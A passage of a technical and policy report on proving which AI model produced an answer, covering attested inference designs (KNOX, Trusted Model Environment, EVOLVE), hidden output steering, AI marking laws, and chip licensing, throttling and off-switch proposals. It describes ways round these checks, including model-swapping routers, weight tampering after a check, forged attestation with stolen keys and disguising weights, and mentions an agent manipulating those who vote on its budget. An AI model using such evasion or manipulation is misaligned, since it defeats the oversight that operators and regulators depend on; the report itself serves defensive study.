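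Frequent renewal makes revocation faster, but a broken connection to the broker can then shut down the bank's letter service. Routine maintenance could also shut it down. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, a new driver or firmware version can change the evidence that a machine presents, so somebody has to update the approved values before the broker will release the key again. The bank would need to agree its update schedule with whoever controls the release policy, even though it owns the servers.

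## Does a passed check show which model produced an answer?

If the bank's gate approves a model at nine in the morning and a customer's letter arrives at two in the afternoon, the check shows which model was on the bank's disk at nine, but not which model wrote the reply. Oesch and colleagues likewise argue that, on small devices, even trustworthy evidence about a stored model covers only one moment and doesn't prove that a later inference used that model.

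Even after a check passes, a reply may not come from the approved model as it was checked. Someone can change the weights in memory after the check, or an employee can load an adapter alongside them. Some services also use a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models, often to save money on easy requests. If the router sends a request to a smaller model, the approved model goes unused, even though every file on the server may still match its signature.

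Three research designs from the second half of 2026, KNOX, the Trusted Model Environment and EVOLVE, aim to show which model produced each answer. Baidu's verification proof had a similar aim, but the patent did not specify what the accelerator had to sign. All three research designs run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They come from overlapping teams around the University of Waterloo in Canada, so their agreement on method is not independent confirmation.

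### From the check to the reply

The table follows the bank's model through the day and marks what each kind of evidence covers.

| Moment | Signature check before start-up | Repeated watermark check | Signed record of each call | Record of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, files on disk | Every signed file | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9:01, model enters memory | Nothing | The blocks it samples | A hash of the weights, taken once | A hash of the whole program, taken once |
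| 11:00, model waits for work | Nothing | The blocks it samples | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 14:00, model reads the letter | Nothing | The blocks it samples | The letter | The letter, and where the program writes and jumps |
| Seconds later, reply leaves | Nothing | Nothing | The reply | The reply, and which code wrote it |

Periodic block sampling shortens the time in which altered weights can go unnoticed, but it produces no evidence about a particular reply. The methods in the last two columns do produce such evidence, though they differ in how much we have to assume about what happened between 9:01 and 14:00.

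### A signed statement for every call

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a system for regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator observes an AI system before its release. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the regulator wants evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. A run proceeds as follows:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor and connects it to an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Both chips can sign evidence about their own state.
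2. Software in the virtual machine hashes the weights once for the whole run. It also creates a signing key, and the hardware vouches for that key.
3. At each call, the software hashes the input and the output and signs a statement that links them to the weights.
4. KNOX adds a record of the call to a chain and, at the end, has the hardware sign a summary of the chain.
5. The regulator checks the manufacturers' signatures, recomputes the chain, and compares the hash of the weights with that of the model the developer claims to have run.

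The statement in step 3 has the form

Sign(H(w, x, y), GPU evidence)

where H is a hash, w stands for the weights, x for the input with its context, and y for the output. In the bank's case, x would be the letter and y the reply. If a router had sent the letter to a smaller model, the statement would contain that model's hash, and the comparison in step 5 would fail.

The chain protects the order of the records. If mᵢ is the hash of record i, the chain's value after that record is

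cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the values together. Each value depends on the one before, so a developer who deleted, altered or moved an embarrassing record would change the final value, which the hardware has signed.

KNOX targets agents, which are models that use tools such as e-mail. A single task can involve one model that plans it, another that carries it out, and a third that judges whether disclosures of personal data comply with privacy law. Each model gets its own statements. A monitor also blocks any tool call that is not in the plan. In tests with simulated tools, it stopped every such call the models attempted. The judge was less reliable. It stopped all unlawful disclosures by two of the models tested, but only 81.8% of those by Gemma-3-12B.

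Producing the evidence takes little time. A hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, and a signature with the virtual machine's own key took about 0.1 milliseconds. With all monitoring on, KNOX added at most 0.083% to the running time for a single agent and 0.419% for several working in parallel. These figures exclude the one-time hash of the weights and the overhead of the TEE itself, which Duddu and colleagues put below 7% based on other groups' benchmarks.

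The design assumes that an attacker may control the server's operating system and may plant instructions in web pages or e-mails that the agent reads. It excludes attacks that need physical access. It also leaves a small gap between checking and use. For each task, KNOX limits what the agent's program may ask the operating system to do, but the hardware's evidence describes the virtual machine as it started. A regulator therefore can't tell from that evidence alone whether KNOX installed the limits. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the limits to the hardware's measurements but have not yet done so.

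### Adapters, system prompts and rewritten answers

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, apply similar statements to a different problem. Several parties want a model to work on their private data without showing the data to each other. Two of them might each have a list of suspicious bank accounts, for example, and want to know which kinds of fraud appear on both. The environment signs

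- the model: σ_M = Sign(H(weights), nonce)
- the input: σ_in = Sign(H(input), nonce)
- the answer: σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. The nonce prevents replay, as it does for key release in section 7. Because the third line contains the first two, changing the model or any input invalidates the statement about the answer.

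The hash of the weights includes the adapter. This closes a gap left by the watermark check in section 4, at least for an adapter that is present during hashing.

The main model may not have written the text that a user receives. A second model checks each answer for private information and rewrites the answer if it finds any. The environment also signs both steps, so a verifier can distinguish the main model's original answer from a rewritten version. A bank whose letters pass through a tone checker or a translation model would need the same kind of record, because evidence about the main model alone would cover only the draft.

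A party can hash its own data and compare the result with the statement, but it sees only hashes of everyone else's. If another party's input is short or predictable, anyone who can list the likely inputs can hash each one and look for a match, although Duddu and He state that the hashes reveal nothing about the private text. Adding a secret random value to the input before hashing would prevent this. Duddu and He suggest such values for a related step, in which one hardware signature serves several parties. With four parties, A to D, the environment hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, hashes those two values into one, and signs it. C then needs only D's hash and the joint hash of A and B to confirm that the signature covers its own result.

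On an Intel server with an H100, hardware signatures added 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time, and signatures with the virtual machine's own key added at most 0.014%. The privacy protection added far more time. The main model answered a question in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, the privacy check took another 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite took 29.4 seconds. An operator who only wants to know which model answered could leave out the privacy check and the rewrite.

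Hashing the weights took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Repeating the hash before every answer would take 20 to 30 times as long as generating the answer, so both designs hash the weights once and reuse the result.

A single hash is enough only for data that stay in protected memory. Programs often leave large files on disk and read each part when they need it, so an attacker who controls the disk could change a part between the hash and the read. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) prevent this for training data by hashing each record as the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so the method uses a hash that gives the same result in any order. In a much simplified version, record hashes of 5, 9 and 4 add up to 18 in any order, and changing a record would usually change the total. The framework added less than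 11% to the time for common operations. A server that reads weights from disk while it runs would need a similar check at each read.

### Evidence about the execution itself

The statements described so far depend on the program in the virtual machine behaving as its designers intended. Machine-learning software has bugs, and an attacker who exploits one can change what the program does after the hardware has measured it. The program might then sign a valid statement about an answer that came from somewhere else.

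EVOLVE, the subject of Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, watches the program while it runs. It borrows the idea from tiny embedded processors, where special hardware does the watching, and replaces that hardware with software. The full procedure is:

1. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that nearly every write to memory goes through a monitor. So does every indirect call, a jump to an address that the program works out as it runs.
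2. The virtual machine starts, and the processor and firmware measure the monitor and the rewritten program.
3. The verifier sends an input, names the model that should process it, and adds a nonce.
4. The monitor stores the input, gives only that model permission to write the output, and starts it.
5. While the model runs, the monitor compares each write and indirect call with its rules.
6. The hardware signs the input, the output, the nonce and four flags that the monitor has set.
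7. The verifier accepts the output only if the signature and the measurements are right and all four flags equal 1.

Two flags record that the requested model started and finished. The third drops to 0 if the program tries to alter the stored input, the monitor or the flags, or if code belonging to another model writes the output. The last drops to 0 if the program jumps into another model's code or into a forbidden part of the monitor. Suppose the bank requests its large model and a manipulated router has the small one write the reply. The small model's code doesn't have permission to write the output, so the verifier gets a 0 and rejects the reply. (The paper's main text has the monitor block such a write, whereas its appendix lets the write go ahead. The flag drops in both versions.)

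The assumed attacker controls everything outside the virtual machine and can exploit bugs in the program inside it. To reduce the risk of bugs in the monitor itself, Chantasantitam and colleagues proved mathematically that its basic checks, such as whether an address lies in a given region, meet their specifications. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the monitor or the compiler.

Watching every write adds more overhead than signing hashes. On an Intel server, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees, which classify data through a series of simple tests, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times. The delays were at most 1.9 milliseconds, but the models were tiny. The largest needed 29 megabytes, less than a hundredth of what an 8-billion-parameter language model needs even at 4 bits per weight.

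EVOLVE doesn't yet work for the bank's letter service. Large language models normally run on GPUs, and the monitor can't see what a GPU writes to its own memory. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating system, but EVOLVE's programs run directly on the firmware. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

The paper's list of violations also omits writes to the requested model's own weights, though it covers writes to the input, the output and the monitor. If an attacker altered those weights after the measurement and the right code then ran on them, all four flags could stay at 1. Storing the weights in read-only memory or hashing them again would close this gap. For models of a few megabytes, hashing before each request might be practical.

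### What else shapes an answer

Two servers can run identical weights and still give systematically different answers. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, examines steering, in which the operator's software adjusts a model's output as the model produces it. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability P(w). Steering can change this to

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · s(w))

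where s(w) is a score that favours or disfavours the token and λ sets the strength. If two product names each have a probability of 50% and the first gets a bonus of 1, its probability rises to 73%. The weights haven't changed, and neither has the text that the model received. A hash of the weights, the input and the output would all be correct.

The bank also couldn't tell from the answers alone whether a bias came from the model's weights or from the software around them, though it could measure the bias. An operator who wants a different set of probabilities Q(w) can choose s(w) = (1/λ) · log(Q(w)/P(w)). The formula then gives exactly Q, provided that Q uses only tokens the original model could have produced. A second model trained to have the probabilities Q would behave identically without any steering.

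The paper is conceptual and presents no evidence that any major provider steers its models secretly. Its proposed remedy is a signed statement about the whole configuration:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

θ stands for the weights, I for the steering policy, S for the sampling settings (how the software picks a token from the probabilities), C for the serving code and t for the time. K is the signing key. Camargo also proposes a list of hashes for each deployment that would add the system prompt, the retrieval system that looks up documents for the model, and any steering of the model's internal values. That list omits the code and the time.

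Neither version includes a particular letter or reply. A complete statement about one reply would need both of Camargo's lists and the input and output hashes that the Waterloo designs sign. The table compares what each covers.

| | KNOX | Trusted Model Environment | EVOLVE | Camargo's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, with adapter | Yes, as part of the program | Yes |
| This input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
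| System prompt | As part of the input | Yes | Not relevant to its models | Yes |
| Sampling and steering | No separate hash | No separate hash | Not relevant to its models | Yes |
| Serving code | Through the hardware's measurement | Through the hardware's measurement | Through the hardware's measurement | Yes |
| Whether the program kept to its rules | No | No | Yes | No |

The measurement of the serving code might already cover fixed steering code, but it would not cover settings that the operator can change while the server runs. Another reason to include the sampling settings in the statement is that, if they contain the random seed, a verifier who has the weights can rerun the same input and compare the replies. However, differences between processors can make the replies differ even when the model is the same.

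Even a complete statement would identify the steering policy without showing whether it is fair. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the provider is using a policy the auditor reviewed earlier, but someone has to do that review first. The signature also doesn't cover changes made outside the measured system. Oesch and colleagues note that even a correctly working accelerator can't prevent tampering with the data before inference or with the results afterwards. A customer who keeps the letter and the reply could detect such changes by comparing both with the hashes in the statement.

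### If the TEE fails

In the Waterloo designs, every statement ultimately depends on a key inside an Intel or NVIDIA chip. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted secrets from commercial server TEEs, including keys that an attacker could use to forge attestation evidence. The most damaging attacks required physical access to the machine, and others required control of its host software. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise that their TEEs will protect against physical attacks of this kind.

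A stolen key would do more harm here than at an ordinary gate. An approved model's hash is not secret, so a forger with the key could sign a statement attributing any reply to that model without running it. The forged statement would pass every check of its signature.

All three designs exclude physical attacks, and Duddu and colleagues concede that KNOX's guarantees would hold only once manufacturers have added defences. The risk depends on who has physical access to the machine. A bank that rents a server has to trust the cloud company's staff and buildings, which it may already do. A regulator is in a weaker position if the developer it is checking runs KNOX in the developer's own data centre, because the developer then has that access. The regulator could insist on a machine in a building that somebody else controls. It could also rerun a random sample of the recorded calls on its own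 hardware, if the developer were willing to share the weights.

Secrets can also leak through side effects such as timing. The Trusted Model Environment prevents one such leak by generating a fixed number of tokens for every answer and discarding the padding, so an observer can't infer an answer's length from the time it took. KNOX leaves timing leaks to other defences. These leaks mainly threaten the privacy of weights and prompts, but a leak that exposes a signing key also threatens the evidence.

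### Stop, warn or continue

A gate also needs a rule for what happens when evidence is bad or missing. A system that fails closed stops when it can't complete a check, while one that fails open carries on. KNOX fails closed. If it can't produce the evidence for an action, it doesn't act, and it records the stop. When several agents share a job, only the affected one halts. EVOLVE in effect issues a warning, because the model may finish its work before the verifier decides whether to discard the output.

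Failing closed causes little trouble for the bank, which can hold the reply until an employee has read it while the customer waits an extra day. The choice is harder for the heart monitor in section 1, and Oesch and colleagues add the case of an operator who grounds a healthy drone by mistake. Even rare false alarms add up. If a hospital group checked 10,000 monitors every hour and had a false alarm once in a million checks, it would wrongly stop a monitor about every four days.

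Oesch and colleagues warn that somebody who can set off a tamper alarm on purpose may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. An attacker can also jam the connection between a device and its verifier, which disables the device if it is set to stop when it loses contact, or lets an altered model keep running if it is set to continue.

Oesch and colleagues leave open what a disconnected device should do. A sensible policy would treat a check that failed differently from one that could not run. A device can verify the signature on its own model without a network, since it needs only a stored public key. If that check fails, the device has evidence that something is wrong. A lost connection prevents only remote attestation and usually has an innocent cause. The table shows one way to apply this distinction.

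| | The local check fails | The device can't reach its verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Letter service | Stop sending and hold the replies for an employee | Hold the replies, or send only routine ones |
| Heart monitor | Alert the staff, ignore the model, and keep a simple alarm for dangerous heart rates | Keep the approved model running and show that nobody has verified it recently |
| Drone | Hand control to basic flight software and land or return | Finish or abandon the current task within a set time, and start no new one |

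In the two physical cases, the device keeps the function that protects people and gives up those functions that depend on an unverified model. This works only if the designers have built a fallback that doesn't need the model, such as a fixed alarm threshold or a simple landing routine. The fallback also needs protection, since an attacker who can force the device into it will know how the device will behave.

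A disconnected device should also reject any new model that it can't verify locally and any older version that its maker has withdrawn. It should record what it does while offline. When the connection returns, it should prove its state again before it receives updates or keys, and the operator should review the record before restoring its full authority. The time limit for working offline depends on the use. A drone could reasonably have minutes, but a heart monitor in a remote clinic may need weeks, during which its owner has to accept that nobody can confirm which model it is running.

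## Which laws call for provenance or watermark checks?

No AI marking law in the EU, California or China requires a chip to find a watermark in a model before running it. These laws cover what a generative service produces or how people obtain the service. Some governments do forbid running particular foreign models on official devices, but they leave each agency to work out how to recognise those models.

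A law can require a company to mark the pictures and text its AI produces, require another party, such as an app store, to check that a service marks its output, or forbid people to run a certain model. A gate that checks a model before it runs can enforce only the ban, and only if it can read the evidence the ban depends on.

### Marking outputs

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December, a deadline that has now passed.

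In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) counts a company as a provider if it develops a system in-house and puts it into service under its own name. A bank in the EU that builds its letter program around the laboratory's model would therefore have to make sure the letters carry marks. It would not have to do so if the model only corrected the grammar of letters employees had written.

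The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes what an adequate mark looks like. Companies that sign this voluntary code mark most files with both digitally signed metadata stating that the content is AI-generated and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is enough, and very short text needs neither. Letters that the bank sends as PDFs need both. Signatories also provide a detection tool, usually free, and test their marks before release, including against ordinary changes such as printing and scanning. A watermark in the choice of words may survive printing, which removes the metadata.

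According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate, though signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. *Article 99* (2024) of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Regulators can also order a system off the market.

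California's AI Transparency Act is narrower, covering only producers of generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Its marking duty applies to images, video and audio but not to text, so the bank's letters would fall outside it. The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026. A covered producer must embed a hidden disclosure that names the producer and the system and is very difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. It must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

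China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Online services must put visible labels on generated content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label marks the content as synthetic, identifies the service and includes a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures set no fines of their own, so authorities punish violations under existing laws.

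### Checks before distribution

China's measures require app stores, when reviewing an app, to ask the developer whether it generates content with AI. If it does, the store must verify the developer's materials on how the app labels that content. The store checks documents about the service, so it could approve an app without seeing its model. Developers must also give regulators such materials when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Platforms that carry content must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers what they found.

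Under California law, from 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the disclosures the act requires. A hosting platform is any website or app that offers Californians the source code or weights of a generative system for download. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this applies whether or not the platform charges for them. The definition sets no minimum size, so the rule could apply to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face.

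The word "knowingly" limits what a hub has to do. The California Legislature did not require hubs to test uploads. A hub that had received a convincing complaint about an image generator would have trouble defending a decision to leave the model online, but one that had never examined the model could say that it didn't know. This gives hubs a reason to respond to complaints but little reason to look for problems themselves. A careful hub could ask uploaders for a signed statement about marking, or run the model and test its images.

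The rule's scope is also unclear. The disclosure duty applies only to producers with more than a million monthly users, but the ban on hosting refers to any generative system that does not place disclosures "pursuant to" that duty. On a broad reading, hubs would have to remove image models from small developers, who have no duty to mark anything. They would also have to remove text-only language models, because the act's disclosures don't apply to text. The narrow reading is more plausible, because a legislature that meant to ban nearly every language model from download sites would presumably have said so.

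The penalty for hubs is uncertain too. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, violators face the act's existing liability of $5,000 per violation. But the provision that counts each day as a separate violation lists producers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but not hosting platforms. A court might therefore have to decide whether to count a hub's violations per model, per download or on some other basis.

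The EU's Article 50 places no equivalent duty on hubs. The European Commission says that open-source systems must comply, but a model released on its own under an open-source licence is a component, and its provider has no marking duty. The company that builds the model into a system has that duty instead.

### Forbidding a model to run

California's law comes closest to requiring someone to stop running a system because its marks are missing. Under the original 2024 act, a covered producer that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system capable of placing disclosures. If the producer learns that the licensee has removed that capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Government lawyers can ask a court to enforce this. A key broker like the one in section 7 could revoke the licence automatically,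 but the act doesn't require one, and someone would first have to notice that the marks were missing.

The EU also bans certain systems for what they produce. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market systems meant to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. A regulator therefore has to examine what a system can do and how its provider limits it, neither of which can be determined from a valid signature or watermark.

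Other bans depend on a model's origin. In January 2025 the governor of Texas banned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app from state-issued devices. A few days later, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. An agency can enforce most of a ban like this with ordinary tools, by blocking the company's website and removing its app.

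DeepSeek also publishes model weights, which other companies can rename, modify and build into their own products. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. A ban on DeepSeek products doesn't clearly cover this model, which has a different name and publisher but mostly the same weights. Before an agency can look for such models, it needs a rule for how much of a DeepSeek model another model can contain before the ban applies.

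Renaming alone is easy to detect. A file's name is not part of its contents, so the hash of a renamed weights file still matches the hash of the original. Saving the weights in another format changes the hash, and so does fine-tuning, but an agency that has both sets of weights can compare them directly. One simple measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where *a* and *b* are the weights of the same layer in the two models, a · b is the sum of the products of matching weights, and ‖a‖ is the length of the list *a*, treated as a direction in space. Identical layers score 1. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by 5% of their original length in a random direction, the score is still about 0.999. Two independently trained layers with 16 million weights each would typically score within a few ten-thousandths of zero. An ordinary fine-tuned copy should therefore be easy to recognise, although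 someone who wants to hide a model's origin can disguise the weights so that this simple comparison fails.

A model trained on another model's answers is harder to classify. The unauthorised model in section 4 had a Llama architecture, from the American company Meta, but was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. If its training started from Meta's weights, a comparison would point to Meta, however much of its behaviour came from DeepSeek. The agency would have to specify in its rule whether such a model counts as Chinese, because what the ban was meant to cover can't be determined by measurement.

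When a contractor offers a model only as an online service, the agency can't inspect the weights. It could test the model's behaviour, but a determined contractor could defeat the methods described in section 6. The agency would do better to approve particular models in advance and require signed evidence that the contractor is running one of them. On its own servers, it could enforce the same list of approved models with the signature gate in section 5. A model of unknown origin then wouldn't run, whereas with a list of banned models, any model the agency failed to recognise would run. The agency would still have to trust the signers' statements about where their models came from.

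The table shows how a gate that inspects only the model would fare under each rule.

| Rule | Who is bound | What counts as evidence | What happens on failure | Would a model gate satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | Marks in the output and a way to detect them | A fine, or removal from the market | No |
| California, marking | Producers with over a million monthly users | Disclosures in images, video and audio, and a detection tool | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | No |
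| California, hosting, from January 2027 | Sites that offer weights or code for download | What the site knows about the system's disclosures | $5,000 per violation | No, because the duty applies before download |
| China, marking | Online generation services | Visible labels and metadata | Penalties under existing laws | No |
| China, app stores | App stores | The developer's materials on labelling | Penalties under existing laws | No |
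| Australia's DeepSeek ban | Federal agencies | Whether something is a DeepSeek product | The agency must remove it | Partly, if it can recognise the product |

### Approved weights and unmarked outputs

A gate that checks weights can't enforce the marking laws because many services add the mark with separate software. When Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, came out in 2022, its reference program put an invisible watermark on each finished picture. The weights did not contain that step, so anyone who ran them with other software got unmarked pictures. A signature check would pass either way because the weights are identical.

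If the bank instead fine-tunes the laboratory's model and keeps the marking software, its letters can meet the EU's requirements even though the model fails the signature check. A gate that enforced Article 50 by checking signatures on weights would therefore block some lawful services and admit some unlawful ones.

The European Commission lets providers add marks in the model, during inference, or after the content is finished. Bontcheva and colleagues use the term "model watermarking" for a mark added to content during inference, which this report calls an output watermark.

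To enforce a marking rule, a gate would need evidence about the software that produces the output as well as the weights. If the weights are encrypted, the key broker could release the key only to an approved program that includes the marking step. This would work well for a laboratory that supplies an encrypted model to the bank, but it can't control open weights, which anyone can run with their own program.

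A gate could instead have the system generate a few samples, then check them with the provider's detection tool before the service opens. The European Commission wants detection tools that ideally run on the user's own device, which would make this test easier to build into a gate. Passing the test would be direct evidence that those samples are marked as the law requires, but it wouldn't cover later output, so the gate would also have to stop anyone from switching the marking off afterwards.

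Building the output mark into the weights would narrow the gap for open models, because the mark would remain if someone changed the surrounding software. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the EU code suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights during training. The final version only encourages model providers to add watermarking at the model level. This change is understandable, since a little fine-tuning badly weakened such a mark in the tests in section 6.

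The final code also acknowledges that software on a user's machine may not be able to keep a signing key secret. Anyone who extracts the key could sign false metadata, so a valid signature on a locally generated picture is weaker evidence than one from a provider's server. For open-source releases, it is enough for the documentation to advise users not to remove metadata marks.

A signature on the weights would help most if the laboratory built a reliable output mark into the weights and published its test results. Bontcheva and colleagues allow a company that builds a system to rely on tests by the model's supplier. The bank could check the signature to show that it was running the version the laboratory had tested. It would still be responsible for the letters it sent, and it would have to test the mark again if it fine-tuned the model.

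## Should chips run only licensed models, and who would hold the keys?

None of the laws in section 9 requires anything of the chip itself. Some researchers would like public rules to require AI chips to stop working unless an authority has recently given permission. The detailed designs so far limit how much computing a chip may do. Nobody has fully worked out the further step of restricting a chip to approved models, which would let whoever signs the permits veto what other people run on their own machines.

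### How a chip gets permission

The basic scheme is called offline licensing. An authority signs a permit, and the chip checks it without needing a network connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls something the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. It works as follows:

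1. When the power comes on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and holds back the operation it controls.
2. The block generates a new nonce (a single-use random number).
3. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authority, over a network or, if necessary, on a storage device.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a permit for that nonce with its private key.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit, and checks that the permit matches the nonce.
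6. If both are right, the block raises its allowance. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops until the next permit arrives.

The permit expires after the chip has performed a set number of operations, not on a set date. A block that performs a billion operations a second would need an allowance of 86.4 trillion operations to work for a day. Counting operations avoids the need for a trusted clock, but an owner who has lost approval can make the remaining allowance last longer by running the chip slowly. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chip then needs a new permit.

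An old permit is useless because it matches only an old nonce. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two permits a day for five years, the authority would sign about 36 trillion permits. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any of the old ones is about 10⁻²⁵.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100. The number of blocks is the main defence, because anyone who wants to run the chip without permission has to defeat most of them without damaging nearby circuits. Petrie's work is a design on paper, with no chip or measurements.

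*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys this and related ideas, drawing on a workshop held in August 2024. The permit it describes carries the chip's device number and a serial number instead of a nonce. The chip rejects permits made for other devices and permits it has already used. To recognize used permits, it needs protected memory that keeps the last serial number when the power is off. A chip without a valid permit could slow down instead of stopping. The survey leaves open what the chip should count (such as arithmetic, clock cycles or data moved) and how to manage permits for hundreds of thousands of chips.

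Some companies already sell chips with related restrictions. Intel On Demand sells licences that unlock certain processor features, and *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* mentions the limits NVIDIA put on cryptocurrency mining with some of its GPUs. These restrictions serve commercial interests, but a permit system for dangerous AI would have to withstand governments and criminal groups with far more to gain from breaking it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that engineers designed today's security components to counter other threats.

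### What a permit for one model would need

Petrie's permit lets a chip compute, whatever the computation is. Petrie mentions permits for specific model weights only as future work. Such a permit might take the form

permit = Sign_K(n, d, a, H(w))

where K is the authority's private key, n is the nonce, d the device number, a the allowance and H(w) the hash of the approved weights. Adding the hash to the permit is easy, but the chip would then have to do several things that the security blocks can't.

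A chip that runs only licensed models would need a protected component to hash the weights as they arrive and prevent later changes to them. It would also need to link that hash to the computation in progress, because a circuit block that controls an addition has no information about which model the numbers belong to.

Recognising a model is even harder, because language models and weather simulations both run on a GPU by multiplying large tables of numbers. If the chip runs simulations without a permit, somebody could present a model as a simulation. Requiring permits for simulations too would mean the authority has to approve every program, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

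Large models also run on several chips at once, each holding part of the weights. Operators divide the same model in different ways, so the permit would have to list a hash for every part in each arrangement. Every quantized or fine-tuned copy would need a new entry too, unless the authority accepted a watermark instead. It would then be approving models it had never examined.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the closest proposal to a chip that runs only approved models. Its design, called flexHEG, puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor can report on what the chip does or enforce rules about it. The rules might come from the chip's owner, a government, or a group of states in which a minimum number must agree. The chip would stop working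 if its owner didn't install regular updates, perhaps every three months.

Under one version of these rules, a chip needs an operating licence for general computing but can always run certain "irrevocably allowed" workloads, such as a particular model, with particular safeguards, that an authority has signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities signed most popular models, most chips used for inference could run without an operating licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. They acknowledge that nobody could withdraw an irrevocable approval, even if the model later proved dangerous.

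FlexHEG is not ready for deployment, according to *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post reports about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider retrofits and firmware changes as well as new chips. Existing hardware could therefore get some of the functions sooner, probably with weaker protection against tampering.

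### Slower chips and voted budgets

Two proposals from 2026 offer options between running normally and stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing a GPU by restricting its memory system. In a simulation of an NVIDIA A100, the chip's shared cache (a store of recently used data) was made to take up to eight times as long to respond. This made calculations typical of a language model writing its answer take five times as long, but hardly affected those for reading a prompt. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size mainly slowed the prompt-reading calculations instead.

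This kind of throttling could give an operator time to investigate suspicious behaviour without shutting down everything else on the chip. But it doesn't identify the model, so it would slow an approved model as much as a forbidden one with similar calculations. Ma, Forzani and colleagues leave others to decide who may trigger the slowdown and when.

In a Princeton thesis, Forzani (2026) implemented and verified a hardware switch that disables or slows a GPU's computation when it receives an authenticated message from a trusted monitor. The switch suits a data centre whose operator wants it to work. A hostile owner could block the message, so Petrie's design instead requires regular permission to continue.

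Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would let the people affected by an AI agent vote on its computing budget. Supporters and objectors spend points from a personal allotment, and each side's score is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual contributions. Five supporters who spend 4 points each score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while one objector who spends 36 scores 36. The agent may run if the difference is large enough, although the objector spent more than all the supporters together. The chip then receives a signed budget for a limited period, up to a ceiling set by safety evaluations, and people can challenge findings that the agent has caused harm.

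The proposal is a mathematical model and has not been tested on real people or chips. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm because they consider a vote inappropriate for it. They also don't solve the serious problem that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

| Proposal | What it controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing, in the survey by O'Gara and colleagues | The amount of work one chip may do | Proposed, with commercial precedents for parts of it |
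| Petrie's embedded off-switch | The same, checked in thousands of places on the chip | Designed on paper |
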